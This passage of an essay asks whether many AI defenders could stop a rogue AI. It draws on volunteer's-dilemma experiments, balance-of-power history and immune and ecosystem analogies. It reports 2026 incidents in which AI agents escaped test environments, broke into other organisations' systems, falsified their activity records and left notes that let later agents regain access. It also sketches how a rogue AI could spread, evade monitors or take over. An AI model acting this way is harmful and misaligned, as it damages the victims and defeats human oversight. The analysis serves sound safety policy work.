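Some AI companies can act more easily than others, and some have much more to lose. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann 1993) showed that, in the equilibrium where everyone acts with some probability, the player who can act most easily is, oddly, the least likely to act. If three people see someone drowning and only one of them can swim, this equilibrium predicts that the two who cannot swim are more likely to jump in. The economist Thomas Schelling's work on tacit coordination suggests a more sensible outcome, in which the swimmer goes because everyone can see who the swimmer is and expects that person to act.

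Diekmann tested this on students at the University of Mannheim, using the answers of 301 who had understood the game. The benefit was always 100 points, which the students could exchange for money. These were some of the results for groups of two:

| Own cost | Other player's cost | Refusals predicted by the equilibrium | Actual refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 39% |
| 10 | 50 | 50% | 5% |
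| 50 | 10 | 10% | 81% |
| 20 | 80 | 80% | 16% |
| 80 | 20 | 20% | 93% |

The students behaved much more as Schelling would expect. When acting cost one player a fifth of what it cost the other, that player almost always acted. This is encouraging if one company or government is plainly the best placed to stop a rogue AI, although it would have to do the work for the others.

Students with a small cost advantage refused more often in a larger group. When a student's cost was 40 and every other player's was 50, the student refused 33% of the time with one other player and 70% of the time with four. If five AI developers have nearly equal models, none may stand out clearly enough for the others to know which of them should act.

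Other experiments suggest that the formula underestimates volunteering in large groups. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that groups without any volunteer became rarer. Adding some random variation to people's choices in the theory could explain this, because in a large group even a few people who volunteer for their own reasons make it unlikely that nobody will. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2019) used groups of 3 to about 100 people and found that willingness to volunteer did not steadily rise or fall with group size.

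Theorists have also changed the assumptions. In *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024), players' costs differ, and the average player is always better off in a larger group because it is more likely to include somebody with a very low cost. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the cost of acting falls sharply when others act too. Suppose that acting costs a lone volunteer 10% of the benefit, each of two volunteers 1%, and each of three 0.1%. The chance that nobody acts is then about 120 in a million with two players and about one in a million with ten. Costs would rarely fall so steeply, but accusing a powerful company is less risky for ten researchers together than for one alone.

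More defenders can therefore mean less safety, but only when one volunteer is enough, all the defenders would lose about as much by acting, and none of them stands out. The experiments also used students playing for small sums. A company is probably less likely than a student to volunteer on impulse, and its lawyers may advise it to wait.

### Whether states united against dominant powers

Countries have long faced a similar problem. When one state threatens to dominate the rest, each of the others wants it stopped but would prefer somebody else to do the fighting. Political scientists call this *buck-passing*. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder argued in 1990 that it depends on whether leaders believe attack or defence has the advantage. Before 1914, European leaders thought attack did, so they tied themselves closely to their allies and followed one another into war. In the 1930s, they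 thought defence did, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped the others would contain Germany. If this is right, confidence that AI favours defence could make companies and governments more likely to wait for others to act.

Buck-passing can also be deliberate. Defense Priorities, a think tank in Washington, favours leaving regional states to maintain the balance of power near them so that the United States can save its resources. That may be sensible for a country protected by two oceans, but it would be riskier for a company facing software that can reach its computers as easily as anyone else's.

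Many scholars of international relations nevertheless expected states to unite in time. Kenneth Waltz, the best known of them, thought that dominance had led to balance throughout recorded history. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, pointed out that nearly all the evidence for this came from modern Europe and its successor, the present global system. They collected eight case studies from elsewhere:

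| System | What happened |
|---|---|
| Middle East, 900–600 BCE | Assyria came to dominate the region despite several coalitions against it |
| Greece, fifth century BCE | Some Greek cities united and drove back Persia, while others stayed out or took Persia's side |
| Rome (two studies) | Greek states asked Rome for help against Macedon, and Rome later ruled them all |
| India, 600–232 BCE | One kingdom absorbed its neighbours and grew into an empire covering most of the subcontinent |
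| China, to 221 BCE | Qin conquered its six remaining rivals |
| The Americas, 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and Incas built empires before the Spanish conquered both |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 | China was the leading power for most of the period, and its neighbours seldom united against it |

Kaufman and colleagues concluded that much of what scholars believed about the balance of power did not fit these cases. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), a journal article presenting the findings, also rejected the idea that systems of states naturally tend towards balance. Eight cases are a small sample, and people may remember some of these systems mainly because they ended in an empire. To guard against this, the book also compares its findings with a database covering most of the known history of international systems.

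The Chinese case is the most worrying for the balance-of-power argument about AI. Qin's rivals were together stronger than Qin and repeatedly allied against it. Qin broke these alliances by threatening some members and offering others separate deals, much as a rogue AI might bargain with its opponents one at a time. In the Roman case, Rhodes and Pergamon asked for Rome's help against Macedon to preserve a balance, but they got a more powerful master instead. People who called on one company's most capable AI to stop another's could make the same mistake.

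Conquerors also had trouble governing distant territory with slow messengers and disloyal officials, which limited some empires more than enemy coalitions did. A rogue AI that could fill its administration with copies of itself would have much less of this trouble.

Some replies to this research defend a narrower theory. Jack Levy and William Thompson, who studied five centuries of European alliances, found that states tended to unite against a land power strong enough to invade them, but not against the leading naval and trading power. Britain's dominance at sea, for example, provoked fewer coalitions than Napoleon's army did. Similarly, an AI system that gained power through trade and useful services might meet little organised resistance until it was too late to stop it.

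Nexon's *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009) reviewed four books on the balance of power and agreed that balance is not the normal state of international politics. He thought scholars might be able to save a weak version of the theory, and explained in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) that it would have to separate the pressures on states from the overall result. Under this version, states may often feel pressure to resist a dominant power and still fail to stop it. The balance-of-power argument about AI depends on the stronger version, since resistance that fails does not protect people.

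Ancient kingdoms also had no authority above them, whereas a government can order AI companies to help one another. The comparison with kingdoms therefore fits rivalry between the United States and China much better than rivalry between two American companies.

### Changing the incentives

The simplest solution to free-riding is for one defender to have so much at stake that it acts alone. A government might do this if its own networks were under attack, and a company might if its business would not survive otherwise. The rest of the world would then be protected without contributing. But a defender strong enough to protect everyone alone may also be strong enough to dominate them, which conflicts with the premise that no system has a decisive lead. The strongest AI might also be the one that has gone rogue.

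Legal penalties for inaction can make defenders more likely to act. In the volunteer's dilemma with ten defenders, if the cost of acting is 10 and the benefit is 100, the chance that nobody acts is 7.7%. If a court would also fine each defender 400 when nobody acted, each would have 500 at stake instead of 100, and that chance would fall to 1.3%.

Varian shows that the best liability rule depends on the task. Where efforts add up, a court should make the organisation that can reduce the risk most cheaply pay for the harm to everyone else. For AI, this would usually be the developer. That rule does not work well where safety depends on the weakest member, so there the law should set a standard of care and punish only those who fall below it. Everyone then also knows what to expect of the others, so nobody has to worry that their effort will be wasted.

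Neither rule works after a successful takeover, because there would be no court left to impose a fine. A legal duty would have to cover things that regulators can check beforehand, such as whether a company patched its systems, kept records and passed on a warning. A badly designed duty could produce many false alarms, since a company that fears punishment for silence has a reason to report everything.

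Companies could instead agree on rules among themselves. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) studied this in the laboratory by letting groups set up institutions to enforce cooperation. Earlier experiments had found that small groups benefited from this option, but in this study groups of eight or twelve almost never set up an institution, unlike groups of four. Three or four leading AI developers might therefore be able to bind themselves to shared rules when a hundred companies could not, though these developers also compete most fiercely and have the most to hide from one another.

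AI could make such agreements easier. Dai and Yudkowsky expected advanced AIs to negotiate quickly and make commitments that others could verify. Honest defenders could use the same abilities to divide the costs of a defence. The companies and governments they work for would have to authorise this in advance, because most of the speed would be lost if a committee had to approve every payment.

Software also has an advantage over armies because copying it costs almost nothing. A patch that one company writes can protect a million others, whereas a division of soldiers in Germany cannot also guard Norway. A large company may pay for the patch and give it away, because the patch costs little compared with what that company alone would otherwise lose. But copying does not solve the weakest-link problem, because somebody still has to install the patch on every machine, and the organisations that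 most need it may be the least able to do so.

### Sharing costs in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face led to several attempts at cooperation, which give some evidence of what companies are willing to share. Morris (2026) reports that Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July with dozens of founding members, including Microsoft, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. Tarre (2026) writes in *Nvidia backs open AI security alliance with tech giants* that the alliance aims to develop open tools that find, fix and disclose weaknesses in software and AI agents. The members also committed to sharing what they build, according to HotHardware.

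The alliance's members have cooperated much faster than Olson's theory might suggest for such a large group, but several also expect to benefit individually. Tarre places the alliance in a wider dispute over whether cyber defence should depend on closed systems from a few providers or on open models, and companies such as Red Hat and Hugging Face have built their businesses on open software. Nvidia's own agent-safety platform is a clearer example of individual benefit. Nvidia advertises its monitoring tool, Sentry, as running on its BlueField-4 hardware, so it can afford to give away some of the software if customers then buy more of its equipment.

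Nvidia can profit from the defence without making it less useful to others. Like Big Atlantis, it has enough to gain that it will pay for a large part of the defence itself. But its interest is in defences that run on its products, and it has less reason to pay for those that need no new equipment, such as helping a small hospital replace old passwords. Tech Wire Asia (2026) lists SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, as a member of the alliance, but does not list OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which probably know the most about how the leading models misbehave.

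Sharing information about failures is a harder test, because it can cost a company money and embarrass it, while most of the benefit goes to others. In August the alliance, which by then had more than 120 members, proposed a reporting scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. According to Bomey and Sabin's *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (Axios, 2026), participating companies would have to disclose certain incidents involving AI agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. The article compares these records to an aircraft's flight recorder.

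An episode from the same summer shows how valuable such reports can be. According to DW, a German broadcaster, the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. It found three cases in which a Claude model had got out of a test and broken into another organisation's systems. Anthropic could learn from OpenAI's failure because Hugging Face and OpenAI had made it public, though OpenAI did so later than it might have. The disclosure embarrassed OpenAI but benefited Anthropic and the three organisations.

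Companies seem to disclose far too little when they have no duty to report. By September, tens of thousands of incidents were under investigation, but the public had heard of only dozens. Many of the incidents were probably minor, and companies may have good reasons to keep quiet about a weakness until they have repaired it. Still, one would expect a gap this large if each company waited for the others to disclose first.

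SAFE would bind only the companies that join, and in late September Bomey and Sabin were still describing it as a proposal. Companies give up little by joining such a scheme while its rules are vague, so the number of members is weak evidence of how much they will contribute. It would be stronger evidence if a leading developer reported a serious incident that outsiders had not noticed, soon enough for its competitors to protect themselves.

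## Immune systems and ecosystems as analogies

White blood cells attack infections all over the body without anyone directing them, and for more than thirty years people have hoped that computers could defend themselves in a similar way. Unlike white blood cells, companies can choose whether to warn one another about a dangerous AI.

In their 1994 paper *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, Stephanie Forrest, Alan Perelson and colleagues treated computer security as the problem of telling a machine's own files from everything else. Their program generates detectors at random and throws away any that match the files it protects. If one of the remaining detectors later matches a protected file, that file has changed. In *Learning from the Immune System*, Somayaji calls this the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer, and thinks it also shows how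 much work remains.

Jeffrey Kephart of IBM warned in *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers* that human experts would soon be unable to keep up with computer viruses, because two or three new ones were appearing each day and some took an expert days to analyse. He argued that humanity could not have survived if a central agency had to defend everyone against every disease, yet people protected their computers this way. In *Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses*, Kephart (1995) reported that IBM's commercial product already included a neural network that detected viruses, while the immune system was still a prototype.

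The comparison returned in 2026 as an argument for having many AIs. The interview that Naam republished in November contrasts a single supreme AI with "decentralized immune defenses", in a passage written by his interviewers. Forrest and Kephart had taken designs from biology and then tested them on computers. Kephart wrote that a mechanism didn't have to describe biology correctly as long as it worked. Naam's interviewers instead treat the success of living systems as a reason to expect that a world of many AIs would be safe, which requires the comparison to be much more accurate.

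### How an immune system works

Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997), in *Principles of a Computer Immune System*, describe the body's several layers of defence. The skin keeps most invaders out, and the body's temperature and acidity hinder some that get in. Scavenger cells then swallow debris and invaders of many kinds. This general response is fast because the body does not first have to produce cells suited to the particular invader.

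The slower, specific response depends on white blood cells called lymphocytes. Each has receptors with a partly random shape and reacts when they fit a molecule on an invader. Some receptors would also fit the body's own proteins, so many lymphocytes mature in an organ called the thymus, which eliminates those that react to them. The survivors circulate for a few days before new ones with different receptors replace them, so an invader that stays longer meets more kinds of lymphocyte.

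A lymphocyte that fits an invader multiplies, and its copies vary slightly through mutation. Those that fit best multiply most, so within days or weeks the body has many cells suited to that invader. Some remain for decades. If the same invader returns, they can eliminate it before the person notices any symptoms.

Each step has a possible counterpart in defence against a rogue AI:

| In the body | Against a rogue AI | In 2026 |
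|---|---|---|
| Barriers | Isolated test environments and limits on what an agent can reach | Common, but OpenAI's test agents got around theirs |
| Fast general response | Monitors that flag or quarantine any agent behaving strangely | Available, but OpenAI took weeks to understand its alerts |
| Slow specific response | Analysis of one attack, followed by a detector or repair made for it | AI reconstructed the Hugging Face attack in hours |
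| Selection | Many varied detectors, of which defenders keep and copy the best | Developers can test monitors on staged attacks, but the reports on Hugging Face describe none that evolved during the attack |
| Memory | Shared records of earlier attacks | Routine for software flaws, but the industry's scheme for AI agents was still a proposal in September |

The attackers had a memory too. OpenAI's agents left notes and other material that later agents used to regain access to the company's systems.

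Kephart's design linked several of these steps. When a computer behaved suspiciously, it would run decoy programs for any virus to infect. It would then compare the infected decoys, pick out a short sequence of the virus's code that was unlikely to occur in ordinary programs, and use it to recognise the virus in future. Finally, it would send neighbouring computers a "kill signal" with instructions for finding and removing the virus. Neighbours that were also infected would pass the signal on.

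IBM was already using most of these components in its laboratory, but the kill signal, which would have made the response decentralised, existed only in theoretical models. The company still tested its detectors centrally and sent them to customers worldwide.

### The cost of a slow response

Suppose an invader doubles every eight hours and the specific immune response takes seven days. The invader doubles 21 times before the response arrives, so one invader becomes 2<sup>21</sup>, or about 2.1 million.

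Real infections usually grow more slowly, partly because the general response is destroying invaders from the start. If it destroys a fraction *f* of them in each eight-hour period, one invader becomes

[2(1 − *f*)]<sup>21</sup>

| Destroyed in each period | Invaders after seven days |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 million |
| 10% | 230,000 |
| 25% | 5,000 |
| 40% | 46 |
| 50% | 1 |

Even a weak general response is valuable. Destroying a tenth of the invaders in each period helps slightly more than getting the specific response a day earlier, which would leave about 260,000 invaders. Memory can help even more. If the specific response takes only one day the second time, the invader doubles only three times, from one to eight.

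Infections also run out of suitable cells, and a disease that kills its victims very quickly may have less chance to spread. A rogue AI would face some similar limits. The most capable models need specialised computers, which are much scarcer than cells and have owners who may notice someone else using them. Copying also takes time, a little over two hours for a terabyte of model weights sent at one gigabit per second.

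But a shortage of computers protects people only if the rogue AI runs out of machines to take over before it has enough to do serious harm. Suppose it starts with 100 machines, there are 200,000 it could use, and the number it controls doubles every eight hours. It would control all of them in less than four days. Unlike a virus, it could also study the defences against it and plan around them. It could gain power without making more copies, by deceiving an official or waiting until people depend on it.

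Attacks on computers can also spread much faster than infections. In 1988 a program called the Internet worm reached hundreds or perhaps thousands of machines in less than a day, about a hundred times as fast as the monthly antivirus updates that Kephart described. *An immune system for cyberspace* (Kephart, Sorkin and Swimmer, 1997) described a system meant to produce and deploy a cure within minutes. That would be fast enough in this example, because the invader would not yet have doubled once. An AI that changed its methods in response would be harder to counter than a virus with fixed code.

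Memory of past attacks has a more basic weakness, because a takeover has to succeed only once and might use a new method. Vaccines prepare the body for a first infection by exposing it to a harmless form of the disease. Developers can similarly stage attacks to train their monitors and staff, but they have to guess what a real rogue AI would do.

### Why cells cooperate

Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, apart from small differences such as those that give lymphocytes their varied receptors. A white blood cell has no offspring outside the body. Its genes reach the next generation only if the body reproduces, so evolution can favour cells that die to protect the rest.

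AI defenders have different owners, who may disagree about the threat or free-ride on one another. The immune system works without central control because its cells follow one genetic design. In this respect a body is closer to a singleton than to Naam's plural world, and it normally attacks cells transplanted from another body.

Copies of one AI model are the closest equivalent to cells with shared genes. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* reports that some agents in the attack on Hugging Face accepted that helping the group could end their own runs. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger compares such a swarm to bees working for their hive. The clearest case in 2026 of AIs cooperating like cells in a body comes from the attackers, and the group they were helping did not include people.

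Shared weights may not be the main reason the agents cooperated. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, letting them exchange messages and encouraging them to achieve goals together. Developers could presumably train defenders to cooperate the same way. The article warns that swarms may be prone to groupthink, which would be a serious fault in defenders meant to notice what others miss.

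### Autoimmunity and cancer

In autoimmune diseases, the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. The equivalent for AI would be defenders that shut down legitimate systems.

Kephart explained why recognising a threat is harder for computers than for bodies. A body's chemistry changes little during its life, so the immune system can usually treat anything unfamiliar as harmful. Rejecting something foreign but harmless seldom matters, except in a transfusion or transplant. Computer users install new software all the time, and they would not tolerate a defence that rejected it. Kephart thought a false alarm could do more harm than a virus, since people might delete good programs or stop using antivirus software.

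The distinction between self and non-self is too simple even in biology. *Immuno Inspired Autonomic System for Cyber Defense* cites a later theory from the immunologist Polly Matzinger, in which the immune system separates "some self from some non-self". The body tolerates food and useful gut bacteria, for example. For AI, this suggests paying more attention to what a system does than to where it came from, since a rogue might be running on its developer's own computers with a valid password.

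Judging behaviour still produces false alarms. Suppose a monitor watches a million legitimate agents and ten rogues. If it catches every rogue but also flags 0.1% of the legitimate agents, it raises 1,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Shutting down every suspect automatically could do a lot of damage, while asking people to check each one would bring back the delay.

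Kephart recognised that software bugs, false positives or malicious users could also trigger the kill signal. His design gives some protection, because a healthy computer does not pass the signal on. But if the signal wrongly identifies a common program as a virus, every computer with that program will appear infected and spread the false alarm. In July 2024, with no attacker involved, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

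Cancer is in some ways a better comparison for a rogue AI than infection, because it begins with the body's own cells. Cancers of the lymphocytes, which are immune cells, correspond to defending AIs that go rogue. Somayaji and colleagues did not assume that any component of a computer would be safe from attack. They pointed out that lymphocytes can protect the body against other compromised lymphocytes, and argued that "mutual protection can stand in for a secure code base". Their argument is very close to the policing version of the balance-of-power argument. Mutual protection also depends on most of the defenders staying healthy and recognising those that are not.

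Cancer shows how an immune system can fail. Tumour cells resemble normal ones, and some tumours suppress the immune cells around them. Cancer causes about one in six deaths worldwide.

The immune system can partly inspect the inside of a cell because cells display fragments of their proteins on the surface. Somayaji and colleagues proposed a similar method for software, which was to monitor short sequences of a program's requests to the operating system. Developers can likewise read records of an AI agent's reasoning and actions. But some viruses interfere with the display of proteins, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records.

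### Checks in an ecosystem

An ecosystem is a better analogy than a body for a world of AIs with different aims, because its members do not share one set of genes. Predators, competitors and mutually useful relationships limit what a species can do.

Predators rarely eliminate their prey. When prey become scarce, some predators starve, and the prey can recover. This may sustain both populations for a long time, but it would be a poor model for AI systems that police rogue ones if a single surviving rogue could cause a catastrophe.

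Competition limits a species by leaving it less food or space, but it does not reward restraint. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten ignore the warning and return with a catch. If the ten used their profits to increase their number by a fifth each season, and the ninety did not expand, they would outnumber the ninety after thirteen seasons. Bariach and Law conclude that people have to make individual AIs well behaved and also change the conditions in which AIs interact, so that good behaviour is not a disadvantage and the system can withstand AIs that behave badly.

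Mutual benefit can protect a weaker species. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves move among their young, although the wolves could easily eat them. One explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily near the monkeys. Powerful AIs might likewise leave people alone if people were useful to them. But this protection may end when the stronger side finds a better alternative. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960, as tractors and cars replaced them.

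Invasive species show what can happen when the usual checks are missing. In 1935, Australians released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging their sugar cane, but they had not tested what else the toads would do. The toads did little to control the beetles, and they spread widely and poisoned many of the native animals that tried to eat them.

An ecosystem can recover without a species that used to dominate it. In the first half of the twentieth century, an imported fungus killed nearly all the mature American chestnuts, perhaps four billion trees. Oaks and other trees filled the gaps, and the forests survived. An ecologist could reasonably call those forests resilient, but their resilience didn't protect the chestnuts. Similarly, a world of many AIs could remain balanced after people had lost control of it, which would still be a takeover by Christiano's definition.

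### Software monoculture

A field planted with one variety of a crop is easy to manage, but a single disease can destroy all of it. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that Microsoft had created a similar danger in computing. Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda could spread quickly because the next computer they attacked was likely to run the same software.

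Geer and colleagues distinguished protection against chance failures from protection against attacks. A spare computer helps if the first one breaks down by chance, but not if both have the same flaw and an attacker can reach them both. Protecting against that attack requires a different kind of computer or operating system. Likewise, a hundred copies of one AI model protect against a broken machine much better than against a trick that works on that model.

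A trade association that had opposed Microsoft in its antitrust case published the report, but said in its introduction that the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job at the security company @Stake after the report appeared. The NZ Herald reported that Microsoft was apparently a major client of the company, and that this led to speculation about why he left.

Microsoft later adopted some of the same reasoning. In March 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would scramble the arrangement of its code, as CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) describes. Without scrambling, a worm on one machine could infect all of the 100 others it tries. If each computer instead uses one of 256 arrangements and the worm gets a single guess at each machine, it infects about 0.4 of them on average, so the outbreak dies out.

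This kind of diversity is easy to adopt because customers can keep using the same product. But it works only against attacks that depend on the arrangement, and an attacker that can discover the arrangement does not have to guess. Giving copies of one AI model different instructions, as Drexler suggested, has a similar limitation.

AI models can also pass harmful ideas to one another. Redwood Research warns that unauthorised coordination among today's models could produce "memetic diseases" that spread into future ones. If most agents were copies of a few models, a message that corrupted one agent might also corrupt millions of others.

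Monocultures are common despite the danger because diversity costs money. Geer (2003), in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, noted that farmers have to put ever more energy and fertiliser into their monocultures. A company that relied on a single AI model might likewise need more and more monitoring and repairs to compensate for flaws that every copy shares. But the company would save the cost of testing several models, and customers would bear part of the risk.

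### Which lessons carry over

Diversity, layered defences, speed and memory are useful for reasons that do not depend on biology. Systems built differently are less likely to share a flaw, and a second layer can catch what the first one misses. Faster responses leave a rogue AI less time to gather resources, and records of one attack help people recognise the next. Engineers can test each of these claims on AI systems.

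The success of living things is much weaker evidence that such defences would be enough, because people can study only the immune systems of species that have survived so far. A skin fungus has driven an estimated 90 amphibian species to extinction in the past half-century, even though all of them had immune systems.

Evolution also improved these defences through an enormous number of deaths. Somayaji and colleagues note that people's immune systems differ, so a disease that gets past one person's defences may not get past another's. This diversity helps the population survive even when many individuals die. A successful AI takeover would affect everyone at once, leaving no unaffected population from which to recover.
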